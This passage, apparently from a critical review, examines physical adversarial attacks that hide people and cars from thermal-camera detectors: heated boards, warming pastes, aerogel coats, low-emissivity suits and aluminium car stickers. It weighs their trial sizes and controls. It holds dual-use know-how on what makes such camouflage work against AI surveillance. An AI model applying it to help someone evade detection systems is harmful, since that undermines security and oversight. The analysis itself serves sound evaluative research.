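where n is the number of frames, m the number of frames per walk and ρ the correlation between two frames from the same walk. For 1,853 frames from seven walks, m is about 265. If ρ were 0, every frame would count in full. At ρ = 0.1 the sample is worth about 68 independent frames, and at ρ = 0.5 about 14.

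This greatly affects the uncertainty. A miss rate of 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 2 percentage points with 1,853 independent frames, but about 26 points with 14. Nobody has published ρ for these videos. AP is not a miss rate, but it is calculated from the same near-identical frames.

Each actor repeated the same path with each board, which largely cancels out differences between people and places. The results are therefore best counted by walk. If the bulbs lowered detection more than the blank board in all seven walks, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 128. The team reported only the pooled result, so readers can't check whether this happened. The effect is probably real, because the gap of almost 20 points is large and the simulation showed an effect in the same direction. But the trial was not precise enough to justify reporting the result to two decimal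 places.

Taking fewer frames from each video reduces duplication but adds no new people or places. The same limits apply to every filmed trial with many frames and few volunteers.

### Heaters, from boards to clothing

Resistors warm up without glowing, so they avoid the most obvious drawback of bulbs. *A Dynamic Thermal IR Display for Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Bendelac, Manville and colleagues, 2021) presented a board with an array of resistors that can show different patterns. The board can only heat, and it has no sensors to measure each resistor's temperature.

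After the bulb board, Zhu, Hu and colleagues fitted clothing with flexible carbon-fibre heaters in *Hiding from infrared detectors in real world with adversarial clothes* (2023). In filmed tests, clothing with a computed arrangement of heaters lowered the AP of YOLOv3 by 43.95%, and clothing with randomly placed heaters lowered it by 19.21%. The random garment is a better control than a blank board because it also contains heaters and is worn the same way. By this comparison, the arrangement accounts for 56% of the effect, close to the figure for the bulbs.

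A more recent design also works against ordinary cameras. Long, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Thermally Activated Dual-Modal Adversarial Clothing against AI Surveillance Systems*, describe a T-shirt that looks plain black until its wearer switches on heating pads about a millimetre thick. The pads have computed polygonal shapes that show up in a thermal image. Their heat also turns a layer of dye transparent at around 30°C, revealing a printed pattern aimed at visible-light detectors. The change takes about 50 seconds.

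In simulation, the pads hid between 80.2% and 88.6% of people, depending on the detector. The paper also reports a success rate above 80% in real surroundings, including a lift, a shopping centre and a street, but it provides only example images and videos as support, without trial counts. It has no filmed control with randomly shaped pads. The examples show that the shirt can work, but the 80% figure is much weaker evidence than the bulb-board result, which has a known number of frames and a matched blank board for comparison.

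### HOTCOLD Block and the InvisDefense coat

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used warming and cooling pastes, which need no battery. The warming paste averages 53°C for six hours, and the cooling paste stays at 24°C for four hours. Each piece is shaped from a three-by-three grid of filled or empty squares, and a particle swarm search chooses the shapes and positions. The pieces can go under another layer of clothing with little change to the thermal image.

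The simulations are well controlled. In the team's main set-up, with four pieces whose sides are 12% of the person's height, the computed design hid 40.4% of people from YOLOv5. Randomly placed pieces hid 17.8%, but some overlapped and so covered less of the body. Without overlaps, they hid 23.9%. The fairest estimate of what the search adds is therefore 16.5 percentage points.

This advantage disappears when the pieces are large. With five pieces at 16% of the person's height, the computed and non-overlapping random designs both hid 77.8%. With seven pieces at 14%, random placement did slightly better, at 73.0% against 71.0%. The paper concludes that its method comprehensively outperforms both kinds of random placement, but its results do not support this at these sizes. The positions hardly matter once enough of the body is covered, as with the large dark ovals in AdvIG's simulations.

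For the physical test, the team recorded eight videos at distances of up to 4 metres and kept one frame per second, which gave 112 images. The ASR was 95.7% at 1 metre, 96.6% at 2, 36.0% at 3 and 31.0% at 4. The average, 64.8%, matches the physical ASR that the AdvGrid paper gives for this attack, but it does not show the fall of about 60 points between 2 and 3 metres. If the images are spread evenly, each distance has 28 images from about two videos, and a single image changes the ASR at that distance by 3.6 points.

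None of the filmed people wore randomly placed pastes, so the physical test can't separate the effect of the design from the effect of wearing any hot and cold patches. The average AP of 73.6% is also hard to interpret, because the images contain two people on average and only one wore the pastes. AP could not fall much below 50% as long as the detector kept finding the other person.

The same university group made a coat called InvisDefense, which won a prize in a cybersecurity contest backed by Huawei. According to Wuhan University (2023), the coat has a printed pattern for daytime cameras and four irregular pieces of temperature-control material for thermal cameras at night. Wei Hui, the first author of HOTCOLD Block, designed the coat's core algorithm. The accounts agree on the coat's design, which also matches the four-piece set-up in HOTCOLD Block, so there is little reason to doubt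 that the coat exists and works on the same principle.

The performance claim is less sound. VICE's *Chinese Students Invent Coat That Makes People Invisible to AI Security Cameras* reports that the coat reduced pedestrian detection accuracy by 57% on campus security cameras. South China Morning Post's *How Chinese students came up with an ‘invisibility cloak’* gives the same figure for "campus testing". None of the three accounts gives the number of people, the distance, the detector, or separate results for the daytime print and the night-time modules. In the simulated tests of HOTCOLD Block, AP fell from 100% to 43.0% on the precision-recall graph, also a drop of 57 points, so the campus figure may be that simulated result. Either way, it can't count as a trial of thermal camouflage, and the team's suggestion that the coat might help in anti-drone combat is untested.

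### AdvDisplay

A thermoelectric cooler is a flat module that pumps heat from one face to the other when a current passes through it. Reversing the current reverses the heat flow, so the same face can be warm or cold. *AdvDisplay* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2025) uses a nine-by-nine grid of these modules. Each module is 4 cm wide and can be set anywhere between 20°C and 50°C, so the grid can show intermediate shades and switch to a new pattern without being rebuilt.

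Sensors measure the temperature of the modules, and a controller adjusts the current according to the error e(t), the difference between the target and the actual temperature:

u(t) = Kₚ e(t) + Kᵢ ∫ e(t) dt + K_d de/dt

If a module is at 31°C and should be at 25°C, the first term gives strong cooling because the error is large. The second builds up if a small error persists, for example because the wearer's body keeps warming the module. The third reduces the cooling when the temperature is falling quickly, which keeps it from dropping well below 25°C. The constants Kₚ, Kᵢ and K_d set the weight of each term.

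Feedback keeps each module near its target but doesn't stop heat from leaking into the neighbouring ones. The team put insulation between the modules and also searched for patterns that leak less. Besides the detector's object score, the program minimises

λ₁ Σ √[(Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ₊₁,ⱼ)² + (Tᵢ,ⱼ − Tᵢ,ⱼ₊₁)²] + λ₂ Σ |Tᵢ,ⱼ − T_air|

The first sum penalises temperature differences between neighbours. A module at 30°C beside modules at 26°C and 27°C adds √(16 + 9) = 5 to it. If those neighbours are at 22°C and 24°C instead, the module adds 10. The second sum penalises differences from the air temperature, which take power to maintain. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each penalty counts.

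| Quantities minimised | ASR in simulation | Heat leakage (relative) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object score only | 59.6% | 0.412 | 253.8 W |
| Object score and neighbour differences | 56.7% | 0.187 | 267.6 W |
| Object score and both penalties | 48.2% | 0.221 | 196.2 W |

Making the pattern buildable and less power-hungry lowered ASR by 11.4 points. The simulated control, a random nine-by-nine display of the same size, hid 29.6% of people. That looks unusually strong, because random displays with six-by-six modules hid 11.7% and those with twelve-by-twelve hid 13.7%. The control's layout probably worked well by chance, which is a good reason to average over many random layouts.

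In the filmed trial, a volunteer who held the display 2 metres from the camera escaped detection in 96.1% of images. The attack success rate fell to about 42% as the distance grew from 1 to 5 metres. It stayed high when the volunteer turned up to 30 degrees to either side, and fell by 12.1% outdoors. The comparison was a second volunteer who held nothing. This shows that the detector was working, but a blank board of the same size would also have hidden most of the torso, and it is unknown how often the detector would have missed someone holding one at 2 metres. Li and colleagues also don't report how many videos or frames they used, so the 96.1% is less informative than the bulb board's lower result.

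The table compares computed and random arrangements for each of the four designs by the fall in AP, the only measure available for all four. In the random arrangements for HOTCOLD Block, the pieces do not overlap.

| Design | Test | Fall in AP, computed | Fall in AP, random | Share due to arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulb board | Simulation | 64.1 | 33.0 | 49% |
| Bulb board | Film | 34.5 | 17.1 | 51% |
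| Heater clothing | Simulation | 66.3 | 31.3 | 53% |
| Heater clothing | Film | 44.0 | 19.2 | 56% |
| HOTCOLD Block | Simulation | 51.8 | 20.1 | 61% |
| AdvDisplay | Simulation | 58.8 | 12.8 | 78% |

The last two shares depend heavily on the measure used. They are 41% for HOTCOLD Block and 39% for AdvDisplay when calculated from the attack success rate (ASR) instead. Only the bulb board and the heater clothing were compared with a random control in filmed tests, and both come from the same group.

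Other groups have had less success with the bulb pattern. In simulations against YOLOv5, it lowered AP from 100% to 85.3% in a test by Wei, Wang and colleagues and to 84.4% in one by Li and colleagues, compared with the original drop of 64.12%. The different detector may explain some of the gap, and the groups, which were testing rival attacks, may not have used the best settings for the bulb pattern. Neither group rebuilt the board and filmed it.

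### What active elements cost the user

The electrical designs need a lot of power for something a person has to carry. A large phone power bank, which holds about 74 watt-hours, can run the bulb board for more than three hours but AdvDisplay for only about 23 minutes. Long and colleagues use such a bank to power their pads, which can produce up to 0.4 watts per square centimetre. At that output, pads covering the largest area the team allowed, 50 by 50 cm, would draw 1,000 watts, so a wearable version has to use much smaller or cooler pads.

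AdvDisplay's 196 watts also end up as heat, roughly twice what a resting person gives off. A module that cools its front face sends the heat it removes, plus the electrical energy it uses, out of the back. The board has to shed this heat, and a camera to the side or behind might detect it. The filmed tests only covered angles up to 30 degrees, so they did not check for this.

Wind raises the power demand further. Li and colleagues use Newton's law of cooling, in which the heat lost to the air each second is

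Q = h A |T − T_air|

where A is the surface area and h depends on the air flow. For a heater 10 cm square that is 10 degrees warmer than the air, a value of h = 10 watts per square metre per degree, typical of fairly still air, gives a loss of 1 watt. If wind raises h to 25, the heater needs 2.5 watts to stay at the same temperature. With a fixed supply of 1 watt, it would be only 4 degrees warmer than the air, and the pattern would lose more than half its contrast. A controlled display can make up the difference by drawing more power, but simple bulbs and resistors can't. The calculation leaves out radiation, which adds a loss of similar size in still air.

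Chemical pastes need no battery or wiring, but they can't be adjusted once in place. Their contrast changes as they run down and as the weather changes. On a frosty night, a piece at 24°C may be warmer than the outer surface of a coat, which would reverse the pattern. The warming paste stays clearly visible in the cold, but it lasts only six hours.

Another problem with bulbs is that they glow. Hu, Yao and colleagues call a hand-held bulb board highly conspicuous, and Hu, Guo and colleagues rate it as not stealthy, unlike heating films and pastes, which fit inside clothing. The journal version of the bulb study covers the board with printed paper designed to fool visible-light detectors too, but people can still easily notice someone carrying a 35 cm square in front of their chest. AdvDisplay is similarly conspicuous, since its modules alone form a square 36 cm wide.

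Chen and colleagues cite heat spreading, losses to the air and rapid battery drain as reasons to control emissivity instead of temperature. They are promoting their own emissivity device, but measurements from AdvDisplay support their points about power and heat spreading. Insulation also needs no battery, because it uses the existing temperature difference between the wearer's body and the air.

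## Trials with insulating and low-emissivity materials on people

Clothing made with insulation or low-emissivity film needs no power and can carry a pattern on every side of the body. Research groups have filmed people wearing both kinds.

### The aerogel shirt

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, wanted a patterned cloth that would still fool a detector after a tailor cut it to make a shirt. They designed a square of 20 by 20 cells, each insulated or bare, that repeats across the cloth. Because a camera sees only part of a garment at a time, their program cropped random pieces of the repeating pattern, bent them like cloth and placed them at random spots on images of people. The finished pattern looks like a QR code in a thermal image.

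Five volunteers wore four shirts in turn: one with the computed pattern, one with a random pattern of the same kind, one insulated all over and one ordinary. They turned on the spot 3, 5 or 7 metres from a fixed camera. The team recorded 120 videos, half of them outdoors, and took 900 frames for each shirt. These numbers are consistent with one ten-second video of each volunteer in each shirt at each distance, both indoors and outdoors.

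| Covering | Fall in AP, simulation | Fall in AP, film |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 87.7% | 64.6% |
| Random pattern | 57.9% | 28.3% |
| Uniform insulation | 30.1% | 22.8% |
| Ordinary shirt | – | 4.0% |

In the recorded videos, the computed arrangement accounts for 36.3 of the 64.6 points, or 56%, the same share as for the heater clothing. The footage is also better than the bulb-board trial's, with about 30 videos per shirt instead of about seven. If two frames from the same video have a correlation of 0.5, the 900 frames carry about as much information as 58 independent frames, compared with 14 for the bulb board. A 36-point gap is too large to be due to chance in a sample of that size, but five people represent few body shapes and ways of moving.

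### Why partial covering can beat complete covering

The fully insulated shirt hid more heat than the patterned one but was much less effective at fooling the detector. A likely reason is that a detector's early layers respond mainly to differences between neighbouring pixels, and complete insulation leaves the pattern of those differences intact.

Suppose a row of pixels crosses a person's chest. The background has a grey level of 80, warm fabric 200 and insulated fabric 110.

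| Shirt | Grey levels across the chest | Differences between neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80, 200, 200, 200, 200, 80 | +120, 0, 0, 0, −120 |
| Fully insulated | 80, 110, 110, 110, 110, 80 | +30, 0, 0, 0, −30 |
| Partly insulated | 80, 110, 200, 110, 200, 80 | +30, +90, −90, +90, −120 |

A fully insulated chest has the same two edges as an uninsulated one, but they are fainter. Detectors are trained on images with many levels of contrast, so they can still detect a person from a faint outline. The head, hands and legs also stay warm. Partial insulation adds strong edges inside the body, where people in the training images rarely have them, and makes the body's true outline uneven.

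Zhu and colleagues used a program to search for a pattern of insulated and bare cells for a shirt. The search included a small penalty for each insulated cell, to save material and let the cloth breathe. When they removed the penalty, the program could insulate every cell, but it still left 48% of them bare.

Chen and colleagues varied the shade of the cells in their simulated patch from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Black cells gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 82.44% and white cells 60.39%, but cells at 0.6, close to the surrounding shade of about 0.7, gave only 34.78%. White cells look warmer than the body and hide no heat, so contrast must explain much of the effect. It does not explain all of it, because the computed patch had a 41% higher ASR than a plain black square of the same size.

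The AdvIG simulations, in which large black ovals hid almost everyone, do not necessarily contradict this. Each oval was surrounded by warm body, which gave it a strong edge all the way round. It was also as dark as the coldest part of the image, whereas real insulation is usually no colder than the air.

The explanation applies only to detectors. None of these trials tested human observers, who might well find a uniformly dim torso harder to notice than a chequered one.

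### The coat designed on a 3D body

The 2022 shirt had its aerogel on the outside, which looked strange, and took seven people 15 days to make. In 2026 Zhu and colleagues replaced it with the coat described earlier, which has 36 aerogel squares hidden on the inside. They recorded 100 videos of eight volunteers turning on the spot, again at 3, 5 and 7 metres, and took 6,000 images, a third for each type of clothing. The detector was YOLOv9, with a threshold of 0.7.

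| Clothing | ASR in simulation | ASR indoors | ASR outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coat | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Randomly placed squares | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Computed squares | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

Both patterned coats contain the same number of squares, so the gap of about 54 points between them comes from how the squares are arranged. That gap is roughly three-quarters of the improvement over an ordinary coat. The trial didn't include a fully insulated coat, so it can't confirm the most surprising result of 2022.

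In a simulation, the attack success rate (ASR) rose from 22.38% with six squares to 86.38% with 36, then fell to 83.73% with 60. Doubling the sides of the 36 squares, which quadrupled their total area, lowered it to 78.12%. Zhu and colleagues see the decline beyond 36 squares as consistent with the weak result for full insulation, but this evidence is indirect, and a drop of less than three points may only mean that extra insulation stops helping.

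The three-point gap between the indoor and outdoor results is also small. The computed coat appeared in about 1,000 indoor images, taken from about 17 videos. With a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same video, these are equivalent to about 33 independent images, which gives an ASR of 80% a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Chance could therefore easily explain the three-point gap, but not the 54-point gap.

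### Posture, time and weather

Crossed arms reduced the coat's ASR more than any other arm position the team tested. It fell from 81.06% to 60.79% for standing volunteers and from 77.51% to 56.19% for seated ones, because their arms covered the squares on the front. Spreading the arms lowered it by about 8 points when standing and 6 when sitting. Each combination had six videos of about ten seconds. The trial did not include bags or equipment, but a rucksack or a vest with pouches would probably hide more of the pattern than crossed arms do.

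The ASR also fell slowly over time, from 83.17% when the volunteers put the coat on to 77.83% after five hours, which suggests that the insulation keeps working for at least that long.

Weather and landscape made little difference to the attack success rate. It was 78.08% in sun, 75.83% under cloud and 74.58% in fog, and it stayed between 75% and 77.2% on city roads, hillsides and riversides. Each figure comes from 1,200 images, but Zhu and colleagues give no matching figures for ordinary coats. The fog result is particularly limited because there is little fog between a camera and a person a few metres away.

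Hot air is a more serious problem. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the fading of the pattern above about 30°C may explain the lower outdoor ASR, but they did not measure the ASR in hot weather. A simple calculation shows why the pattern should fade. The outer surface of clothing has a temperature somewhere between that of the skin, about 34°C, and that of the air. Suppose bare fabric is three-quarters of the way from air temperature to skin temperature, and fabric over insulation only a quarter of the way. The contrast is then

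contrast = (0.75 − 0.25) × (34 − air temperature)

This gives a contrast of 12 degrees in air at 10°C, 7 degrees at 20°C and only 2 degrees at 30°C. At 34°C the contrast disappears. Better insulation can't solve the problem, because even a perfect insulator would leave the surface at air temperature.

### A single patch on the front

Wei and colleagues also tested their aerogel patch on pedestrians. A single patch takes about half an hour to make, much less than a garment, but it protects the wearer from only one side. At a threshold of 0.5, it hid a standing person 4 metres away in 94.67% of indoor frames from straight ahead and 83.38% from 30 degrees to the side. The ASR was 87.70% outdoors, 77.25% at 6 metres and 76.70% when the person sat down. The team suggests that six or more patches around the body might protect the wearer from every direction, but did not test this.

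These figures are much less certain than those for the coat. Each comes from about 200 frames of a 20-second recording, during which the person moved by no more than 5 degrees. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, such a recording provides only as much information as about two independent observations. Wei and colleagues do not say how many people took part. They did not film patches with other shapes or positions, so only their simulations show that the computed shape and position matter. The trial is good evidence that the patch can hide someone under favourable conditions, but the small differences between angles mean little.

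### Clothing for paired cameras

Some detectors combine images from a visible-light camera and a thermal camera, so a person hidden from one may still show up in the other. Kim, Yu and Ro (2023), in *Multispectral Invisible Coating*, measured how much this helps the detector. In simulation, a thermal pattern alone lowered its AP from 94.4% to 80.9%, and a visible pattern alone lowered it to 83.2%. Attacking both images lowered it to 12.1%. Thermal camouflage alone would therefore be a weak defence against this detector, at least when there is enough light for the visible camera.

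The team made a suit from fabric with a printed pattern and covered parts of it with transparent window film that has a low emissivity. One film has an emissivity of 0.06 and the other 0.4. Together with the bare fabric, which has an emissivity of about 0.9, they give three shades in a thermal image. By the approximate rule given earlier, if the suit is at 30°C and its surroundings are at 20°C, the three materials appear to be at

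- 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 29°C for bare fabric
- 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 20 = 24°C for the first film
- 0.06 × 30 + 0.94 × 20 = 20.6°C for the second film

In simulation, adding a middle shade to two-shade patterns increased the drop in AP from 59.2 to 82.3 points, while patterns with ten shades lowered AP by 87.0 points. A passive garment with three shades can therefore achieve most of the reduction possible with a heater that has many settings.

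As with the film on the car panel, the contrast disappears if the suit cools to the temperature of its surroundings. *MEC-Patch*, which simulates patches on vehicles, argues that emissivity patterns keep their relative contrast when the air temperature changes. However, its formula leaves out the reflected radiation that removes the contrast in this example.

Kim and colleagues filmed the suit at distances of 6 to 12 metres, in 30 videos totalling 5,400 frames. They present the results only as graphs and give no figures for an ordinary suit or a random pattern, so it is unclear how much the computed pattern contributed. South Korea's defence procurement agency and its Agency for Defense Development funded the work.

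The films also block about 30% of visible light, which dulls the print underneath. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern*, presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, avoids this by placing printed fabric and aluminium film side by side. This makes the design harder to compute, because the film has a fixed colour and each square of it added to change the thermal image removes a square of print from the visible one.

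At each step, the team's program split the squares into two new random groups. In one group, about 70% of the squares, it held the choice of material fixed and improved the colours. In the other, it held the colours fixed and improved the choice of material. In simulation, this raised the attack success rate against the thermal detector from 46.4% to 99.4%.

Five volunteers wore the clothing in groups of two to four. The team recorded 116 videos indoors and outdoors, from morning to nightfall, at distances of 2 to 15 metres and from all sides. It extracted one pair of images per second, 5,220 pairs in total, and used a threshold of 0.6. Three of the detectors combine the two cameras by merging the images at the start (early fusion), the features computed from them (mid-fusion) or the final detections (late fusion). The other two use one camera each.

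| Detector | Ordinary clothes | Random pattern | Rival patch | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion | 15.2% | 15.6% | 33.4% | 73.5% |
| Mid-fusion | 19.6% | 21.5% | 33.3% | 76.5% |
| Late fusion | 15.3% | 15.3% | 27.6% | 79.2% |
| Visible only | 9.4% | 8.8% | 21.0% | 61.2% |
| Thermal only | 11.6% | 9.7% | 22.2% | 64.4% |

The random pattern worked no better than ordinary clothes, so nearly all the improvement comes from the computed arrangement. In the coat trial, however, random squares of aerogel had added 15 to 19 points. The difference could be due to the material, the detector or the threshold, so each new material needs its own random control.

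The last two rows overstate the protection against a system that runs both single-camera detectors and raises an alarm if either finds someone. To stay hidden, the wearer has to escape both detectors in the same pair of images. Given the two ASRs, this would happen in 25.6% to 61.2% of pairs, depending on how much the misses overlap, or in about 39% if the misses were independent.

### AdvDyn

AdvDyn comes from China's National University of Defense Technology. Chen and colleagues used a different objective from most other teams. Instead of lowering the object score directly, they worked on features, the lists of numbers that a detector computes for each part of an image before it decides what is there. Their program looks for a pattern that makes a person's features resemble those of the background and differ from those of the same person without the pattern. In simplified form, it minimises

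L = −ln(1 − b) − ln(p)

where b is the difference from the background's features and p the difference from the unpatterned person's, both between 0 and 1. A pattern with b = 0.2 and p = 0.7 scores 0.58, while one with b = 0.6 and p = 0.3 scores 2.12, so the program prefers the first. (The paper calls both quantities similarities, but the formula matches its stated aim only if they are differences.)

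The team built a fixed patch of aluminium foil and insulating tape for the upper body, and an array of 24 cells that switch electrically to change the pattern. For each kind of patch, the team designed one pattern for open country and another for urban scenes. It also made a general-purpose foil pattern.

| Patch | Pattern | ASR indoors | ASR in the field | ASR in urban scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
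| Foil | General | 94.45% | 82.42% | 52.78% |
| Foil | Field | 93.26% | 91.18% | 31.03% |
| Foil | Urban | 93.68% | 68.57% | 80.43% |
| Switchable | Field | – | 82.35% | 41.67% |
| Switchable | Urban | – | 68.63% | 56.25% |

The paper's abstract does not clearly distinguish the two kinds of patch. It gives an average ASR of 76.55% for static patches, which is the mean of the three results for the general foil pattern. It then gives a maximum of 91.55% for dynamic patches, but the switchable array's highest ASR was 82.35%. The result closest to 91.55% is 91.18%, for the foil field pattern. The text also reports a 28.4% improvement for that pattern over the general one in the field, but the reported ASRs differ by only 8.76 percentage points.

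The indoor foil result is strong. It comes from 24 videos of 100 frames each, filmed at distances of 2 to 8 metres and angles of up to 45 degrees. The threshold was a strict 0.3, and the detector found a person without the pattern 98.7% of the time. The videos did not include a control with randomly arranged foil, but random patches hid only 5.43% of people in simulation.

The background mattered far more than it did for the aerogel coat. Foil reflects its surroundings, so it looks very cold under an open sky and warmer between sunlit buildings, which may partly explain why the general pattern did worse in urban scenes. But reflection can't explain why the field and urban patterns, made from the same foil, differed by 49 points in those scenes. Chen and colleagues think the background matters because a pattern has to interfere with the features that stand out in its setting, which are straight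 edges and regular shapes in urban scenes and fine, irregular texture in vegetation.

The threshold may also explain why the background seemed to have so little effect on the coat's performance. A pattern that lowers a person's detection score to 0.2 in a field and 0.5 in a street would evade detection in both places at the 0.7 threshold used for the coat, but only in the field at a threshold of 0.3.

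The outdoor samples appear to have been very small, because the reported percentages match fractions with small denominators. For foil in urban scenes, 31.03% is 9 out of 29, 52.78% is 19 out of 36 and 80.43% is 37 out of 46. The results for the switchable array match counts out of 51 in the field and 48 in urban scenes. Larger samples could produce the same percentages, but hundreds of images would rarely give so many fractions this simple.

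If these are the real counts, the difference between the matched and mismatched foil patterns in urban scenes is still too large to be chance. The evidence for the switchable array is weaker because its matched pattern did better by 13.7 points in the field and 14.6 in urban scenes, while the margins of error are about 16 and 20 points even if every image was independent.

The array's practical advantage is also small so far. If it always showed the right pattern, its ASR would average 69.3% over the two outdoor settings, compared with 67.6% for the general foil pattern, which never changes. The array has fewer cells than the foil patch and a narrower range of emissivity, so better hardware could widen the gap. But a device that switches patterns needs a way to recognise its surroundings, which Chen and colleagues leave to future work.

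### Who took part and who ran the tests

| Trial | Volunteers | Videos | Filmed comparisons with reported figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aerogel shirt | 5 | 120 | Ordinary, random, fully insulated |
| Aerogel coat | 8 | 100 | Ordinary, random |
| Aerogel patch | Not stated | About 20 seconds per condition | None |
| Low-emissivity suit | Not stated | 30 | None |
| Visible-thermal clothing | 5 | 116 | Ordinary, random, rival patch |
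| AdvDyn foil, indoors | Not stated | 24 | No pattern |

The three trials that state the number of volunteers had 18 in total, and some people may have taken part more than once. Such small groups can show that a pattern works, but not how its success varies with the wearer's build, gait or the clothing underneath.

Most measurements involved one target at a time, and Chen and colleagues list the lack of tests with several people as a limitation. The visible-thermal clothing is the main exception, but its ASR is calculated per person. If three people each escaped detection 64.4% of the time and the misses were independent, all three would escape in the same image only about 27% of the time. A searcher who finds one person in a group is likely to look for the others.

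All three trials with random controls come from the same group at Tsinghua University, which also made the bulb board and the heater clothing. Its results are consistent across five designs, but another laboratory could choose scenes, label images and train detectors differently. In every trial, the designers of the pattern also ran the test, chose the places, distances and threshold, and knew which garment was expected to perform best.

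The rival patch in the visible-thermal trial gives some idea of how a pattern can perform when another group makes it. Wei and colleagues had designed the patch to work against both kinds of camera, and the Tsinghua group's version hid people in 21% to 33% of images. The test was hard for this patch because it works only within about 30 degrees of straight ahead, and the group filmed people from all sides. If the views were evenly spread, the patch faced the camera closely enough in only about a sixth of them.

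## Trials on vehicles and in views from above

In 2024, Zhu and colleagues tested aluminium stickers on a real car, the first thermal attack anyone had tried on one. They suggest that one reason for the lack of earlier trials is that vehicles vary much more than people as sources of heat. People are fairly predictable because their skin stays near 34°C in most weather and clothing covers most of it.

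### Why a car is harder to model than a person

Aluminium film can make a strong pattern on one panel of a car and a faint one on another, because the panels can differ in temperature by tens of degrees. Suppose the bonnet over a running engine is at 60°C, a door is at 25°C and the surroundings are at 20°C. By the approximate rule given earlier, the paint appears to be at 52°C on the bonnet and 24°C on the door, while the film appears to be at 24°C on the bonnet and 20.5°C on the door. The film therefore appears 28 degrees cooler than the paint around it on the bonnet, but only 3.5 degrees cooler on the door.

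A car's heat pattern also depends on its recent use and on sunshine. After ten minutes of idling, the bonnet is warm and the tyres are cool, while a long drive or a heavy load also heats the tyres, brakes and exhaust. Sunshine warms the roof and one side, and warms dark paint more than white.

A car's shape adds another difficulty. Its panels are large and curved and face in every direction, so a camera sees different panels from each position. Zhu and colleagues wanted one set of stickers to work from all sides, so they could not use the flat image editing that most simulations of people rely on. They chose a Mercedes-Benz A200L because one of them had one, photographed it with a thermal camera while its engine was running, cut the photographs into parts and pasted them onto a 3D model.

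The model contains one heat pattern for one type of car. During the search, the program randomly varied the outline, position and grey level of the stickers to allow for errors in cutting and placing them. It did not vary the car itself, which always had a hot engine.

### The aluminium stickers

Each sticker's outline began as the shadow of a 3D blob. The program could change the shape of the blob, the direction of the shadow and its place on the car. It minimised the detector's object score plus four penalties for rough shapes. One penalty is the average of

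1 − cos α

over all pairs of neighbouring facets on the blob, where α is the angle between the directions they face. Facets that face the same way add nothing, while a pair 60 degrees apart adds 0.5, so spikes are costly. A flat outline would have been simpler, but it needs rules to stop it from crossing itself or splitting into pieces, and Zhu and colleagues think those rules exclude many good designs. The final design had five stickers, spread over the doors, roof, bonnet and rear.

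For the physical trial, the team used two real A200Ls, one black and one white, on a sunny day at about 25°C. They tested each car with the computed stickers, with randomly shaped stickers, and without stickers. They recorded 30 videos of about two minutes each in outdoor and underground car parks and took 3,688 images from them. The detector was Faster R-CNN with a threshold of 0.6.

| Test | ASR, computed stickers | ASR, random shapes | ASR, no stickers |
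|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 96.31% | 18.26% | 2.10% |
| 1:24 scale models | 84.86% | 35.37% | 19.08% |
| Real cars, engine running | 91.49% | 6.21% | 0.66% |
| Real cars, engine off for an hour | 88.42% | 5.72% | 1.86% |

With the engine running, the computed arrangement of the stickers accounts for 85 of the 91 points of difference between stickered and plain cars. This 94% share is well above the half to three-quarters found in most of the clothing trials. The detector kept finding other cars that drove past or stood nearby, so it was working.

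As in the trials on people, images from the same video are correlated, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images. If the team divided the videos evenly, each combination of stickers and engine state had five videos and about 615 images. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same video, those 615 images give about as much information as 10 independent ones, and the margin of error on the 91.49% is about 17 percentage points. The 85-point gap is far too large to be due to chance. The three-point drop after the engine stopped could be due to chance, although physics predicts a small drop as the panels cool.

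An hour is also a short time for a car to cool on a warm, sunny day, since sunshine can keep the panels warm with the engine off. Zhu and colleagues did not test a car that had cooled completely, such as one left overnight in an underground car park. The film would have almost no contrast on such a car.

The trial provides little evidence about views from above, because the camera stood on a tripod 1 to 2 metres high. An A200L is about 1.45 metres tall. From 5 metres away, a camera at a height of 2 metres views the roof at an angle of about 6 degrees. At that angle, a roof sticker extending 1 metre away from the camera takes up as much of the image as an upright strip 11 cm tall. At a height of 1 metre, the camera cannot capture the roof at all. The stickers on the doors, bonnet and rear must have produced nearly all of the effect.

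Only the simulation and the scale-model trial included steep views. The simulation covered every direction from level to vertical, but only at distances of 1 to 8 metres. The ASR exceeded 80% for most views but dipped at 2 metres and along the car's front-to-back axis. For the scale models, the team used a turntable and heated the cars with hot water to imitate a running engine.

The scale models are weaker evidence than the real cars. The detector missed 19% of them even without stickers, and the computed stickers beat random shapes by 49 points, compared with 85 on the real cars. The ASR of 84.86% is an average over all angles, so it does not show how well the stickers worked from overhead. Zhu and colleagues argue that model cars look quite different from real ones in a thermal image because they have no engine and are made of different materials.

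### The aerogel patch against an aerial detector

Wei and colleagues reported that their aerogel patch succeeded in 696 of 750 video frames. They tested it against Rotated Cascade R-CNN, which draws tilted boxes to fit vehicles that point in any direction when seen from above. Despite the choice of detector, the details do not support reading the result as a test of hiding a car from an aircraft.

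The vehicles in Wei and colleagues' trial were probably toys. The paper does not say so, but Zhu and colleagues list the trial as one of only two earlier infrared attacks on model cars. Zhu and colleagues add that both attacks worked only within a limited range of views, such as from level height and within 30 degrees of straight ahead. Wei and colleagues filmed from several angles and distances but do not give an altitude.

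The detector may also be poorly suited to thermal video. For aerial vehicle detection, Wei and colleagues cite VEDAI, a collection of colour and near-infrared photographs in which a car's brightness depends on reflected light, not heat. If the detector was trained on VEDAI, thermal video was unfamiliar input, and the detector may have been easier to fool than one trained on thermal images.

The detector found the uncovered vehicle beside the patched one, which is a useful check, but Wei and colleagues filmed no vehicle with a patch of another shape as a control. All 750 frames came from one video. With a correlation of 0.5 between frames, they provide about as much information as two independent observations.

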